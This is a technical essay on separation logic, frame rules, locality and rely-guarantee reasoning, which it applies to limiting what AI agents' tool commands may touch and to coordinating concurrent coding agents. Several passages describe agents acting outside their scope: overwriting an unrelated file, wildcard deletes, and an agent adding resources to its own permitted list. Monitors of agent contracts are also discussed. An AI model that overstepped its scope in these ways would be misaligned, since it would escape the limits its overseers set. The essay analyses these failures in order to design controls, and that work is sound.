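An abstract name in a modifies clause works only if its owner maintains the mapping from the name to the concrete state. In Dafny, the owner is the class, and the verifier checks that the mapping is maintained. If the programmer deletes the last line of Insert, the new node is missing from Repr, so Valid() is false at the end and the method fails verification before any caller can rely on it.

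A person might tell an AI agent to change nothing outside "the staging environment", the copy of a system on which a team tests its software. That phrase is also an abstract name, for a collection of servers, databases and passwords that may change every week. The operations team is the obvious choice to maintain the list of what the name covers, but if a colleague connects a staging server to the live customer database for an afternoon, the team gets no warning comparable to a failed proof that the name now covers more than they meant. The agent could update the list itself whenever it starts a new server, much as Insert updates Repr. Insert can do this safely because its modifies clause refers to the set as it was before the call, and because a verifier has checked that only new objects join the set. If the agent could add an existing database to its own list, it would be setting its own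 limits.

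## Why does the separation-logic frame rule hold, and when does it fail?

A Viper specification needs no modifies clause because the precondition determines what the procedure may access. The idea comes from separation logic, which Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds, Hongseok Yang and others developed around 2000. Its frame rule lets a verifier prove something about a command by considering only the memory it uses, then add any fact about the rest. This is sound only if the command is local, meaning that extra state neither changes what the command does nor is changed by it. Commands that read and write memory in ordinary programming languages are local, but many of the commands an AI agent runs on files and web services are not.

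### Points-to assertions and the separating conjunction

*Separation Logic* (Reynolds, 2002) splits the state into a store, which gives each variable a value, and a heap, which gives a value to each address in a finite set. The notation [e] means the contents of the cell at address e. A program can read a cell with x := [e], overwrite it with [e] := e′, free it with dispose e, and allocate a new one with x := cons(e). If it tries to read, overwrite or free a cell that the heap doesn't contain, it faults and the run ends.

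Four forms of assertion describe the heap:

    emp       the heap is empty
    x ↦ 3     the heap is a single cell, at address x, containing 3
    x ↦ −     the heap is a single cell, at address x, with any contents
    P * Q     the heap splits into two disjoint parts, one satisfying P and the other Q

The last is the separating conjunction. The points-to assertion x ↦ 3 is true only of a heap with exactly one cell, so x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 2 describes a heap of exactly two cells, and x and y must be different addresses. For the same reason, x ↦ 1 * x ↦ 1 is never true. The ordinary conjunction "x ↦ 3 and y ↦ 3" is true only if x and y are the same address, because both halves describe the same one-cell heap.

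Reynolds motivates the new conjunction with a loop that reverses a linked list in place. At each pass, i points to the part still to be reversed and j to the part already done. The loop malfunctions if these two lists share a node, so in ordinary logic its invariant, the assertion that must hold at every pass, needs a clause ruling out sharing. If the program also has a list x that the loop should leave alone, the invariant needs another clause to keep x apart from the other two. In separation logic, the part of the invariant about sharing is just "list i * list j * list x". With ten lists, there would be 45 pairs to keep apart, which separation logic can express with nine stars.

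### From one cell to a larger heap

The rule of constancy extends what Hoare's axiom of assignment does for a single assignment to any command:

    from    {P} C {Q}
    infer   {P and R} C {Q and R}      if C assigns to no variable in R

Reynolds shows that a heap makes it unsound. Let C be [x] := 4 and let R be y ↦ 3. The command changes a cell but assigns to no variable, so the rule applies and gives

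    {x ↦ − and y ↦ 3}  [x] := 4  {x ↦ 4 and y ↦ 3}

The precondition holds when x and y are the same address and its cell contains 3. Afterwards the cell contains 4, so the postcondition is false. O'Hearn's frame rule avoids this by using the separating conjunction:

    from    {P} C {Q}
    infer   {P * R} C {Q * R}          if C assigns to no variable in R

A proof about one cell now extends to a larger heap in two lines:

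    1.  {x ↦ −}          [x] := 4  {x ↦ 4}            rule for overwriting a cell
    2.  {x ↦ − * y ↦ 3}  [x] := 4  {x ↦ 4 * y ↦ 3}    frame rule, with R = y ↦ 3

Suppose x is 10, y is 20, and the heap has 7 at address 10 and 3 at address 20. P describes the first cell and R describes the second. The command changes the first cell to 4 and leaves the second at 3. The proof would be the same length if R described a list with a million nodes.

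The postcondition is again a separating conjunction, so the proof can continue with [y] := 5, using x ↦ 4 as the frame. Under dynamic frames, a caller needed the swinging pivots requirement to know that two structures were still disjoint after a call, whereas here the postcondition of each step states that they are. New cells need no special treatment either. For example, allocation satisfies {emp} x := cons(5) {x ↦ 5}, and framing this with an R that doesn't mention x gives the postcondition x ↦ 5 * R, so the new cell is distinct from everything R describes.

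The side condition is there because the star divides cells but not variables. Without it, the valid triple {emp} x := 5 {emp} would lead to

    {y ↦ x}  x := 5  {y ↦ x}

which is false if x was 3 before. The condition amounts to a small modifies clause for variables, and a tool can work it out from the text of C by collecting every variable that C assigns to. Calcagno, O'Hearn and Yang (2007), in *Local Action and Abstract Separation Logic*, avoid it altogether, since in their example language the star divides the variables as well as the cells.

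### What the triple itself claims

Besides its usual meaning, a Hoare triple {P} C {Q} in separation logic requires that C doesn't fault from any state satisfying P. Since x ↦ − describes a heap with exactly one cell, a triple with that precondition implies that C can run safely with that cell as its entire heap.

The frame rule depends on treating a triple as false if its command can fault from a state that satisfies the precondition. For example, the command in {emp} [x] := 4 {emp} faults on an empty heap, because there is no cell at x. If a fault counted as a failure to terminate, the triple would be vacuously true, because no run would finish. The frame rule would then give {x ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 3}, which is false. In separation logic the fault makes the original triple false, so the frame rule can't be used to derive the second one from it.

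The precondition of a valid triple must therefore mention every cell C uses, except those C allocates. Reynolds calls this property tightness. It means the precondition can also serve as a footprint, for reads as well as writes, since x := [y] also faults if there is no cell at y.

Like a modifies clause, a precondition can cover more than it needs to. Line 2 of the proof above is a valid specification of [x] := 4, even though the command never touches y. Line 1 is more useful, because the frame rule can widen a footprint but cannot narrow one. Yang showed that from one valid triple about a command, such as line 1, a verifier can derive every other triple that follows from it, using the frame rule and a few standard rules that don't depend on the command.

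Postconditions are equally strict. If a procedure C allocates a scratch cell and does not free it, {emp} C {emp} is false because the heap is not empty at the end. The specifier has to mention the leftover cell or write "* true", which allows any additional cells.

### Safety monotonicity and the frame property

Yang and O'Hearn identified in 2002 what a command must satisfy for the rule to be sound. Write h0 · h1 for the union of two heaps with no addresses in common. The command needs two properties:

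    Safety monotonicity
        If C cannot fault on h0, it cannot fault on h0 · h1.

Frame property
        If C cannot fault on h0, and a run of C on h0 · h1 ends in h′,
        then some run of C on h0 ends in an h0′ such that h′ = h0′ · h1.

Safety monotonicity means that extra memory never causes a fault. The frame property means that every run on the larger heap corresponds to a run on the smaller one and leaves the extra memory unchanged.

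The soundness proof uses safety monotonicity and the frame property. Suppose {P} C {Q} is valid, C assigns to no variable in R, and the program starts in a heap that satisfies P * R. This heap is h0 · h1, where h0 satisfies P and h1 satisfies R. The triple implies that C cannot fault on h0, so by safety monotonicity it cannot fault on the whole heap. If C terminates there in h′, the frame property implies that h′ is h0′ · h1 for some h0′ that C could have reached from h0. The triple then implies that h0′ satisfies Q. Since the cells in h1 and the variables in R are unchanged, h1 still satisfies R. The final heap therefore satisfies Q * R.

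Calcagno and colleagues report that the frame rule is sound for a command if and only if the command has both properties. If a command lacks either one, the rule will therefore derive a false triple from some valid one.

Their own contribution is to state the requirement for any kind of state that comes apart into pieces. A *separation algebra* is a set of states with an operation • that combines two separate states into one. The order of combining doesn't matter, there is an empty state, and removing a known piece leaves a definite remainder. Heaps are one example. A command is a function f that takes a state to the set of states it may end in, or to ⊤ if it may fault. It is a local action if

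    f(σ1 • σ2) ⊑ f(σ1) * {σ2}      for all separate states σ1 and σ2

Here ⊑ is set inclusion, except that ⊤ is larger than every set, and combining ⊤ with anything gives ⊤. If f may fault on σ1, the right-hand side is ⊤ and the condition holds trivially. If f cannot fault on σ1, the right-hand side is an ordinary set, so the left-hand side cannot be ⊤ either, which is safety monotonicity. Every outcome on the left must also be an outcome of f on σ1 with σ2 attached, which is the frame property.

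Calcagno and colleagues also show that sequences, choices and loops built from local actions are themselves local, so a verifier needs to check locality only for a language's primitive commands. Their soundness proof for concurrent separation logic, which covers programs running side by side on separate resources, also relies on locality.

### Two commands that break the rule

Calcagno and colleagues give the example of a command that always leaves the heap empty. Call it freeall. It satisfies {emp} freeall {emp}, since it cannot fault and an empty heap stays empty. Framing this with y ↦ 3 gives

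    {y ↦ 3}  freeall  {y ↦ 3}

which is false, because freeall destroys the cell at y. The command has safety monotonicity but not the frame property. The cell at y is extra state, and the final heap doesn't contain it. Another of their examples is a command that sets every allocated cell to 0. They remark that such commands are not definable in the languages separation logic usually deals with, and typically not in C or Java. A program in these languages normally reaches a cell through an address it already has, and no built-in command means "whatever else is there".

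The other failure is less obvious, because the command leaves every existing cell alone. Suppose that addresses start at 1 and that x := alloc() always takes the lowest free one. On an empty heap it always returns 1, so this triple is valid:

    {emp}  x := alloc()  {x ↦ − and x = 1}

If we frame it with y ↦ 3 and y is 1, that address is taken, so alloc returns 2 and the postcondition is false. The frame property fails again, because the run on the larger heap ends with x = 2 and no run on the empty heap does. The extra cell affects the result even though it doesn't change.

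Separation logic fixes this by making allocation nondeterministic. In Reynolds's language, alloc may return any free address. A run on the empty heap can then also end with x = 2, and the frame property holds. The triple with x = 1 is no longer valid. Only {emp} x := alloc() {x ↦ −} remains provable, and the frame rule can safely extend it. A real allocator may still pick the lowest address every time. The logic already allows each of its runs, so anything a verifier proves about the nondeterministic version is also true of the real allocator. The only drawback is that no proof can depend on which address the program gets.

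The frame rule can fail when an allocator runs out of memory, even if allocation is nondeterministic. Reynolds assumes an endless supply of free addresses, so allocation always succeeds. On a real machine, a program that runs safely in a small heap may crash in a larger one because the extra data has used up the space, which violates safety monotonicity.

### Shared structures and other kinds of state

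Sometimes the frame rule is sound but doesn't apply. Reynolds specifies a procedure that copies a tree by calling itself on each of its two subtrees. The subtrees share no nodes, so the frame rule can carry the second one through the call that copies the first. The procedure also works on a structure with shared nodes, but there the star doesn't hold between the two parts, so the specifier has to join them with an ordinary "and". Reynolds argues that the frame rule should not apply in this case, because a specification that requires only the first part to keep its meaning would let the procedure change the second. Suppose the first part represents ((3 · 4) · (5 · 6)) and the second is the node for (5 · 6) inside it. Under that specification, the procedure could swap the contents of the two inner nodes and the pointers to them. The first part would still represent the same expression, but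 the second would now represent (3 · 4). His remedy is a stronger specification, under which every property the heap had before the call still holds afterwards.

The rule itself can also fail for a new kind of state, so it must be proved sound again. In probabilistic separation logic, variables have random values, and P * Q means that P and Q hold of statistically independent parts of memory. Barthe, Hsu and Liao, who introduced this logic, gave its frame rule two extra side conditions. One restricts which variables the postcondition may mention. The other requires the precondition to guarantee that certain variables, including any the program may read before writing, have values.

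Jereb and Simpson (2025), in *Safety, Relative Tightness and the Probabilistic Frame Rule*, show that both conditions become unnecessary if the triple rules out faults, as it does for heaps. Their counterexample without that guarantee is the command X := X mod 2, with an empty precondition and the postcondition that X is 0 or 1. Suppose a single coin toss has set both X and Y to 0 or both to 1, and take "Y is 0 or 1" as the frame. The separating conjunction holds at the start because the empty precondition doesn't involve any variables. The frame rule would then imply that X and Y are independent afterwards, but the command leaves X unchanged, so they still match. If faults make a triple false, this triple is false, because the empty precondition allows a state in which X has no value, and the command faults there. A precondition that makes the triple true has to mention X, and the separating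 conjunction then requires X and Y to be independent from the start.

*Hyper Separation Logic (extended version)* (2026) extends the frame rule to properties that compare several runs of a program, for example, that public outputs don't reveal secret inputs. The extended rule needs three side conditions.

In other settings the difficulty is the size of the footprint. Wheelhouse (2012) describes a formal specification of the Document Object Model, the standard library through which programs edit web pages and other tree-shaped documents. He and his colleagues couldn't find small specifications for all its commands. They had none for appendChild, which attaches a node to a new parent and may first have to remove it from elsewhere in the tree. File systems are trees too, and moving a folder raises a similar difficulty.

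### Which agent commands are local?

*Uniqueness is Separation* (2026) describes the effect of the frame rule in both directions: unrelated state cannot affect the program, and the program cannot affect unrelated state. The commands an agent uses can fail in either direction. To apply the locality condition to them, treat the file system as a heap whose addresses are file paths and whose values are file contents. (Calcagno and colleagues mention a similar model of hierarchical storage, with sequences of field names as addresses.)

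| Command | Does it leave extra state alone? | Is its result independent of extra state? | What would make it local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite one existing file | yes | yes | nothing more |
| Delete every file matching `*.log` | no | yes | a footprint that includes the directory's list of files |
| Report free disk space | yes | no | leaving the number open, or a footprint that includes the whole disk |
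| Call an opaque web service | unknown | unknown | treating all the state the service can reach as one piece |

Editing one named file is the closest match to [x] := 4, but many editing tools create the file if it doesn't exist. Such a tool runs without a fault on an empty file system and creates a new file. If we add an old file at the same path to the starting state, the tool destroys it, so the command isn't local. Treating "absent" as one of the values a path can have fixes this. The footprint then includes the path whether or not a file exists there, and the tool faults if the state it runs on doesn't include that path. Links can also make two paths lead to the same file, so the model has to identify files by something other than their paths, just as verifiers identify a location by its object and field.

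A command C that deletes a directory's log files by wildcard is a milder form of freeall. If the directory has no log files, C does nothing, so {emp} C {emp} holds. Framing that triple with a log file gives a false triple, because C deletes the file. C becomes local if the state includes the directory's list of files as a single value. Its footprint must then contain the list and every matching file on it, so a frame can't add a log file that isn't on the list. But C's footprint now overlaps with that of any command that creates a file in the same directory, even if the new file is not a log.

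A command that reports free disk space changes nothing, so an empty modifies clause would be correct. The frame rule still fails for it in the same way as for the lowest-address allocator. If 60 GB are free and someone adds an unrelated 20 GB video, the command returns 40. If an agent deletes old backups whenever less than 50 GB is free, adding the video causes it to delete them, although the video has nothing to do with its task. As with the allocator, the specification can allow any number, so that the agent's plan has to be correct whatever the command returns.

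The caller of an opaque web service cannot inspect its code. A call that reserves a meeting room might change one record, or it might also cancel a conflicting booking and email everyone affected. An operator could look for such effects by making the same call with and without some extra bookings in place. If the results differ by more than the extra bookings, the call isn't local. Matching results can't prove locality, however many there are, and the operator can't vary state they don't know about. Treating everything the service can reach as one piece of state is safer, but then the frame rule can no longer separate two calls about unrelated rooms.

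*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) sketches how separation logic might apply to agents. Each action would come with a certificate covering only the resources the action reads and writes, and frame rules would extend these certificates to a larger context. The paper has compiled proofs for a basic Hoare-logic version, but the separation-logic version is only an outline. To make it sound, someone would have to show that each tool is local. This could be done once for a tool that edits one file, but a tool that runs any shell command has no fixed footprint, so its locality depends on the command.

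### When a tool strays

The fault in separation logic occurs in a hypothetical run, on a heap that contains only the cells the precondition describes. In the actual run the rest of the heap is present, so a command that accesses cells outside its footprint usually succeeds. Reynolds points out that a verified program still needs no runtime checks for memory faults, provided it starts in a state that satisfies its precondition, because the proof has already ruled them out.

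An agent usually has no proof of this kind. Suppose its task concerns only reports/q3.csv, and it overwrites reports/q2.csv by mistake. No triple whose precondition covers only q3.csv is valid for that command. But the file system contains q2.csv and the agent has permission to write to it, so the tool overwrites the file and returns a success message. Even when a tool fails, the run doesn't end as it would after a fault in the logic, because the agent receives the error message as text and may try another path.

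A developer could carry out the imagined run by first trying the agent's commands on a copy of the directory that contains only q3.csv. Trying to delete q2.csv would then cause an error, because the file isn't there. But if the task is to delete q3.csv and the agent deletes `*.csv` instead, the trial finishes without an error and produces the requested result. In the real directory, the same command also deletes q2.csv. To prevent that, the developer would have to confine the real run so that the command can't reach q2.csv there either.

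## What protects a footprint when others act on the same state?

Confining an agent's commands to q3.csv protects the other files from the agent. It doesn't stop a colleague or a second agent from rewriting q3.csv while the agent is working, because a frame condition limits only what one procedure changes. Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, explained that ordinary specifications assume a sequential program runs in an environment that does not change. A variable therefore keeps the last value the program gave it, and the operating system is responsible for ensuring this.

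The procedure test sets x to 2, calls inc and asserts that x is still 2. If another program sets x to 17 during the call, the assertion fails, even though inc has the clause "modifies y" and writes only to y. A tool that checks each of inc's writes reports no error, while one that compares x before and after the call wrongly attributes the other program's change to inc. The proof needs a guarantee that either the other program cannot access x or nothing it does to x can make the assertion false.

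### The parallel rule

Concurrent separation logic keeps programs away from each other's state. O'Hearn devised it in 2001 and 2002 but could not prove it sound, and Brookes later supplied the proof. Its main rule is

    from    {P1} C1 {Q1}  and  {P2} C2 {Q2}
    infer   {P1 * P2}  C1 ∥ C2  {Q1 * Q2}

where C1 ∥ C2 runs both commands at once. As with the frame rule, there is a side condition about variables: neither command may change a variable that the other one's triple mentions. The rule works because a valid triple rules out faults, so C1 never touches the cells that P2 describes.

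The star is essential. The commands [x] := 4 and [x] := 5 both have the precondition x ↦ −. If the rule used "and", it would give the postcondition "x ↦ 4 and x ↦ 5", which no heap satisfies. With the star, no heap satisfies the combined precondition, so the rule's conclusion applies to no starting heap.

*Concurrent Separation Logic* (Brookes and O'Hearn, 2016) uses a parallel merge sort as an example. Two recursive calls sort the two halves of an array at the same time, and the proof of each call mentions only its own half. Owicki and Gries's earlier method would require checking that no step of one call can falsify any assertion in the other's proof. Hoare's 1972 rules avoided such checks but treated the whole array as one variable, so they would reject the program.

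Giving each coding agent its own files is an informal use of the parallel rule. *CoAgent* (2026) lists it as one of the three methods in current use, along with running one agent at a time and giving each agent a copy to merge later. But nobody has proved that the agents stay within their files. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes a refactoring of the Django web framework in which three agents each own a separate package. Two of them also edit the same test file, and one agent's setup code replaces the other's. The tests still pass because they run against the wrong setup.

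Even if each agent's edits are listed accurately, their branches may still conflict. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) replayed merges between agents' branches and found that 47.3% of the textual conflicts occurred between branches whose authors had edited different files. The edits listed in a pull request (a proposal to merge a branch) are not the same as the differences Git compares in a merge, so a footprint for editing certain files doesn't cover merging the branch.

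### Locks and ownership transfer

Programs often have to share state. Concurrent separation logic allows this if they take turns through a lock, and it attaches a *resource invariant* to each lock. This is an assertion about the shared state that must hold whenever nobody has the lock. If RI is the invariant of lock r, the rule is

    from    {(P * RI) and B} C {Q * RI}
    infer   {P}  with r when B do C  {Q}

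The command waits until the lock is free and B is true, then runs C while holding the lock. C may use the shared state and temporarily break the invariant, but C must restore the invariant before it ends. Outside the command, the program's triple doesn't mention the shared state.

The boundary between private and shared state can move. In Brookes and O'Hearn's example, one thread allocates a cell and puts its address into a buffer, and another takes the address out and frees the cell. The invariant is that the buffer owns the cell when it is full and owns nothing when it is empty. The two operations then have the specifications

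    {x ↦ −}  put(x)  {emp}
    {emp}    get(y)  {y ↦ −}

After put, the first thread still has the cell's address, but its proof can no longer justify using the cell. In this *ownership transfer*, put passes the right to use the cell to the buffer, and get passes it to the second thread. No two threads ever own the cell at once, even though both use it outside the lock.

For the transfer to be definite, the invariant has to be precise, meaning that it picks out exactly one piece of the heap. If the invariant is "true", which any heap satisfies, and a thread that owns one cell enters and leaves the lock without doing anything, a verifier could prove either that the thread kept the cell or that it left the cell behind. Hoare logic normally allows a verifier to join two valid postconditions with "and", which here would describe a heap that is both empty and not empty. Reynolds discovered this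 problem, and Brookes's proof avoids it by requiring precise invariants. *Precision and the Conjunction Rule in Concurrent Separation Logic* (2011) shows that imprecise invariants are also sound if the logic drops the rule for joining postconditions.

### Rely and guarantee

A lock doesn't help when an agent must depend on a fact about shared state while not holding the lock. Jones's method addresses this by adding two conditions to a specification. The *rely* describes the changes others may make, and the *guarantee* limits the changes the program itself may make. Both are relations between an earlier state and a later one. Each must allow the state to stay the same, and must also allow the combined effect of any series of changes it permits, because others may take many steps between two steps of the program.

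An assertion P is *stable* under a rely R if the changes that R permits cannot make it false:

    for all states s and s′:  if P(s) and R(s, s′), then P(s′)

Every assertion that a program's proof uses between steps must be stable under its rely. When several programs run together, each one's guarantee must also imply the rely of every other:

    if G1(s, s′) then R2(s, s′),  and  if G2(s, s′) then R1(s, s′)

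In Jones's main example, several tasks search an array for the first element with some property. They share a variable t, the lowest index found so far. Each task relies on t never increasing, and guarantees that it will change t only by lowering it to the index of an element that has the property. A task that reads an out-of-date t may do unnecessary work, but it cannot get a wrong answer.

The developers can compare these conditions before anyone writes the programs. Jones considered this the main advantage over the method of Owicki and Gries, in which a conflict might appear only after both programs and their proofs were finished. If a specification omits the conditions, his default rely is that nothing changes, and his default guarantee permits any change. Two such specifications always fail the comparison. Two agents whose instructions describe only their own tasks have the same problem,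 since each needs the repository to stay unchanged and neither has promised not to change it.

### A quota of 100 calls

Suppose two agents, A and B, share an account that allows 100 calls to a web service. A will finish its work with an upload that takes 40 calls, so at least 40 must remain when the upload starts.

In the separation style, let tokens(n) be the right to make n calls. Amounts add up, so tokens(100) is the same as tokens(40) * tokens(60). One call uses up one token, and a call without a token counts as a fault. If A gets 40 tokens and B gets 60, of which it uses 25, the parallel rule gives

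    {tokens(40)}  A  {emp}        {tokens(60)}  B  {tokens(35)}
    {tokens(40) * tokens(60)}  A ∥ B  {tokens(35)}

A's proof doesn't mention B. If the agents don't agree on the shares in advance, a lock called pool can hold the tokens, with a variable left for their number and the invariant tokens(left). A reserves its share with

    {emp}  with pool when left ≥ 40 do left := left − 40  {tokens(40)}

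If `left` was 100, A takes 40 tokens and 60 remain in the pool. If B has already taken 61, only 39 remain and A waits, perhaps forever. The triple is still valid because it covers only runs that finish.

The rely-guarantee style uses a single number, q, for the calls remaining. A needs q ≥ 40 to be stable until its upload starts, and whether it is depends on what A relies on others to do.

| A's rely | A change from q = 45 | Is q ≥ 40 stable? |
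|---|---|---|
| q′ ≤ q | 39 is allowed | no |
| q′ = q, or 40 ≤ q′ < q | 40 is allowed, 39 is not | yes |
| q′ = q | none is allowed | yes, but B can never make a call |

The middle rely is the useful one. It also protects the upload once it has begun, because q ≥ 39 is stable after A's first call, q ≥ 38 after the second, and so on. B must adopt this relation as its guarantee. B needs only the rely q′ ≤ q, which A satisfies by never adding calls to the account. A limit on the size of each change, such as "B takes at most 60", would not work as a rely, because B could take 60 and then another 40 while keeping each change within the limit.

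B can break its guarantee even if it checks q before acting. Suppose B sees that q is 41, but A makes a call before B does. B's call then takes q from 40 to 39. The mistake shows up in the proof, because "q > 40" is not stable under B's rely. B needs a single operation that makes the call only if more than 40 remain. Jones had the same difficulty with t and assigned it to a separate task that compares and updates it in one step.

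The relation is also wasteful. If A finishes its upload first and leaves 60 calls, B may take only 20 of them, whereas with tokens it could take all 60. The specifier can fix this by replacing the constant 40 with a variable that, like A's tokens, tracks how many calls A still needs.

### Combining the two methods

RGSep, which Vafeiadis and Parkinson introduced in 2007, divides the state into a private part for each thread and a shared part. The star alone protects private state, so assertions about it need no stability check. For the shared part, the specifier lists the permitted actions, and assertions must be stable under the actions of the other threads. If A keeps a draft in its own directory, A's proof can treat the draft as it would in a sequential program and needs a rely only for q.

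Iris, a more general logic from 2015, lets the specifier choose the algebra of resources. The tokens above are an example of resources that exist only in the proof, and an invariant would connect them to the real counter by requiring q to equal their total number. Brookes and O'Hearn also describe work that expresses rely-guarantee reasoning inside a separation logic by admitting only assertions that are stable under interference.

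These methods can handle real software, but they take a lot of work. Brookes and O'Hearn report that a team that verified key modules of a commercial operating-system kernel spent four person-years on the framework and one person-year on the first module, then six person-months on about 900 further lines of C.

If agents share a repository, each agent's working copy could be the private part and the main branch could be the shared part. A protocol might allow an agent to add commits to the main branch but never to rewrite existing ones. "Commit 4f2a is on the main branch" would then be stable, but "the main branch passes its tests" would not, because another agent's commit could make a test fail.

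### What exists for agents

No system with published measurements appears to apply rely-guarantee reasoning to concurrent agents. The measured systems use simpler methods, such as locks, version checks and claims on files.

Claim Plane comes closest to a declared footprint. Each coding agent declares what it intends to change, and a program with no language model decides which agents may run together. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested the system on 30 pairs of features for Python projects, with three runs per pair under each policy. A run passed if both features worked and the combined code passed its tests.

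| Policy | Runs that passed | Runs done one agent after the other |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 21 of 90 | 0 |
| Static: declarations fixed before coding | 45 of 90 | 87 |
| Dynamic: part of the declaration held in reserve | 20 of 90 | 36 |
| Always one agent after the other | 45 of 90 | 90 |

The static policy more than doubled the number of passes, but only by almost never letting the agents work at the same time. It ran them in sequence even in 42 of the 45 runs that the benchmark labelled free of conflict. The dynamic policy was more selective, but it stopped 46 runs because an agent tried to write outside its declaration. In 45 of those runs, the declaration included the file but not the lines the agent tried to change. A modifies clause can also be too wide or too narrow, but a programmer can correct it and run the verifier again, whereas Claim Plane had no procedure for amending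 a declaration during a task.

The study's 30 pairs come from only seven tasks, and the 95% interval for the gain over no coordination runs from 9.6 to 60 percentage points. Nikolaev also made the model calls one at a time, so the study doesn't measure speedup.

Mraz and colleagues found that, on the Django task, a plan that ordered all conflicting steps succeeded and ran 1.23 times as fast as doing everything in sequence. However, the planner found the missing dependencies only after an earlier plan had failed.

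Other systems place fewer requirements on agents. In *AgentRoom* (2026), agents announce which file they are editing, but other agents may ignore the announcement. The paper reports no semantic conflicts in its main set of runs and says that products from Cursor, Anthropic and JetBrains use the same pattern. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) is closer to a rely condition. Its premise is that only the files an agent has read need to stay unchanged while the agent reasons, and its system detects changes to those files by comparing version numbers.

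A language model may take seconds or minutes to produce a write, and any lock it holds in the meantime can keep other agents waiting. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) found that locking raised costs by a factor of up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Letting agents proceed and rejecting a write if its inputs had changed added about 8% on one workload. Khan also gives machine-checked proofs that both methods prevent an agent from committing work based on out-of-date values. The proofs use isolation levels, a concept from databases, instead of relies and guarantees, and they assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input.

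### People and services that have promised nothing

Nikolaev acknowledges that Claim Plane can enforce a declaration only on writes that pass through it. A person who edits the repository directly has made no declaration. Khan constructs a travel-booking scenario in which an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins to draft a reservation. Before it finishes, the user moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent books the old date. The user has done nothing wrong, since nobody asked them to guarantee that the date would stay fixed.

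Jones's rules account for such outsiders by requiring that whatever the agents rely on follow from what the whole system relies on about its surroundings. A verifier can compare one agent's guarantee with another's rely, but outsiders give no guarantee, so the system's rely is just an assumption about people and services. In the quota example, a colleague might run a script on the same account, or the provider might cut the allowance to 50. Either could leave A with fewer than 40 calls, even if B kept its guarantee.

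The operator can sometimes replace the assumption with a control. If the provider can issue A a separate key with its own allowance of 40 calls, the colleague's script can't use them. A repository can also reject any attempt to rewrite the main branch. These controls protect against people who don't know about the rely, but not against the administrator who sets them or the provider that runs them.

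Where no such control exists, the agent can test the assumption when it acts. Mraz and colleagues propose that external services accept writes that take effect only if the state the agent read is still current. If the booking service supported this, the reservation for 14 June would fail and the agent would have to read the date again. A separate check just before the booking would leave the same gap as B's check of the quota.

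A monitor can also check the assumption during the run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) attaches an assumption and a guarantee to one agent's sequence of tool calls. In its example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. This separation lets an operator tell whether the agent or its surroundings failed. Under Jones's definition, a program has no obligations once its rely is broken, so an agent's specification also needs an instruction for that case, such as to stop and ask. If A's monitor reports during the upload that the colleague's script has used some of the 40 calls, A can stop, but it will already have sent part of the upload.

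## Does a footprint have to cover what is read?

Modifies clauses, relies and guarantees all limit changes to the state. A program can respect every one of them and still put what it reads in the wrong place. Suppose a procedure publishes a team's sales figure, and the state also contains a confidential salary:

    procedure publish()
      modifies report
    { report := sales + salary }

The body writes only to report, so a verifier accepts the clause, and callers can rightly assume that the salary is unchanged. But anyone who knows the sales figure can subtract it from the report to get the salary. Separation logic doesn't prevent this either. If the salary is in a heap cell, the precondition has to mention that cell. A caller can learn from this that the procedure may read the salary, but not that the salary ends up in the report.

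### Noninterference

The standard definition of secrecy for programs goes back to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer in 1982. Divide the inputs and outputs into public and secret ones. A program satisfies *noninterference* if any two runs that agree on the public inputs also agree on the public outputs:

    if    public inputs of run 1  = public inputs of run 2
    then  public outputs of run 1 = public outputs of run 2

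The procedure `publish` fails this test. When sales are 100, a salary of 50 gives a report of 150, and a salary of 60 gives 160.

A tool can check a modifies clause one run at a time, because a single write outside the clause is a violation. Noninterference compares runs, so no single run can violate it. For example, suppose three programs each read the salary and then write one digit to the report. The first always writes 0, the second always writes 1, and the third writes 1 if the salary is over 50 and 0 otherwise. Only the third leaks information about the salary. Yet each of its runs reads and writes the same values as a run of one of the other two, so a test that checks runs one at a time and accepts the first two programs must also accept the third.

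The three programs also have the same read and write footprints, so no list of locations can distinguish them. A list that forbids reading the salary would stop the leak, but it would also reject the two programs that read the salary and never use it. Dafny's reads clause for framing functions is a ban of this kind, since a function's result cannot depend on anything outside the clause. A list that allows the read doesn't limit where the salary may go. For example, a manager might want an agent to use the salaries in a private budget and the sales figures in a public report. The read list would have to include both files, so it couldn't keep the salaries out of the report.

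### Carrying secrecy through the frame rule

Noninterference is too strict for a program that makes arbitrary choices, because two runs with the same inputs can differ by chance. *Generalized noninterference* allows for this by requiring that, for any two runs with the same public inputs, there is a possible third run with those public inputs, the secret of run 1 and the public output of run 2. Someone who sees the output of run 2 then cannot rule out the secret of run 1. A program that adds an arbitrary number from 0 to 9 to a secret and publishes the result does not meet this requirement, because a secret of 5 could not produce a published 52. The definition does not account for how likely each output is.

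Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier (2026), in *Hyper Separation Logic*, prove such properties for programs with a heap. Their assertions describe a set of states from different runs instead of a single state. Roughly, P ⋆ F holds of a set if every state in it splits into two disjoint parts, so that the first parts together satisfy P and the second parts together satisfy F. The frame rule keeps its usual shape:

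    from    [P] C [Q]
    infer   [P ⋆ F] C [Q ⋆ F]

Its three side conditions each rule out a false conclusion. C must not assign to a variable in F, as in ordinary separation logic. F must not require that a run with some property exists, because after C this would imply that some run finishes, and C may loop forever. F must also describe only normal states, not ones in which the program has already failed. C doesn't execute from a failed state, so framing a triple for x := 5 with failed states would make the postcondition false, because x would never become 5.

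Their main example is a program that satisfies generalized noninterference:

    x, y := split(l);  o := compute(x, h);  r := [o] + [y]

The cell at l is public, the cell at h is secret, and r is the public output. split is deterministic by its specification, so runs that agree on the contents of l also agree on the contents of x and y. The specification of compute is generalized noninterference, with x as the public input, h as the secret and o as the public output.

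1. The call to split doesn't use h, so the proof sets h aside as a frame and restores it afterwards. All runs now agree on the contents of x and y.
2. The call to compute doesn't use y. The frame "every run has a cell at y" would be sound, but it would lose the fact that the runs agree on what the cell contains. The proof therefore uses the frame "any two runs have the same value at y", which still holds after the call.
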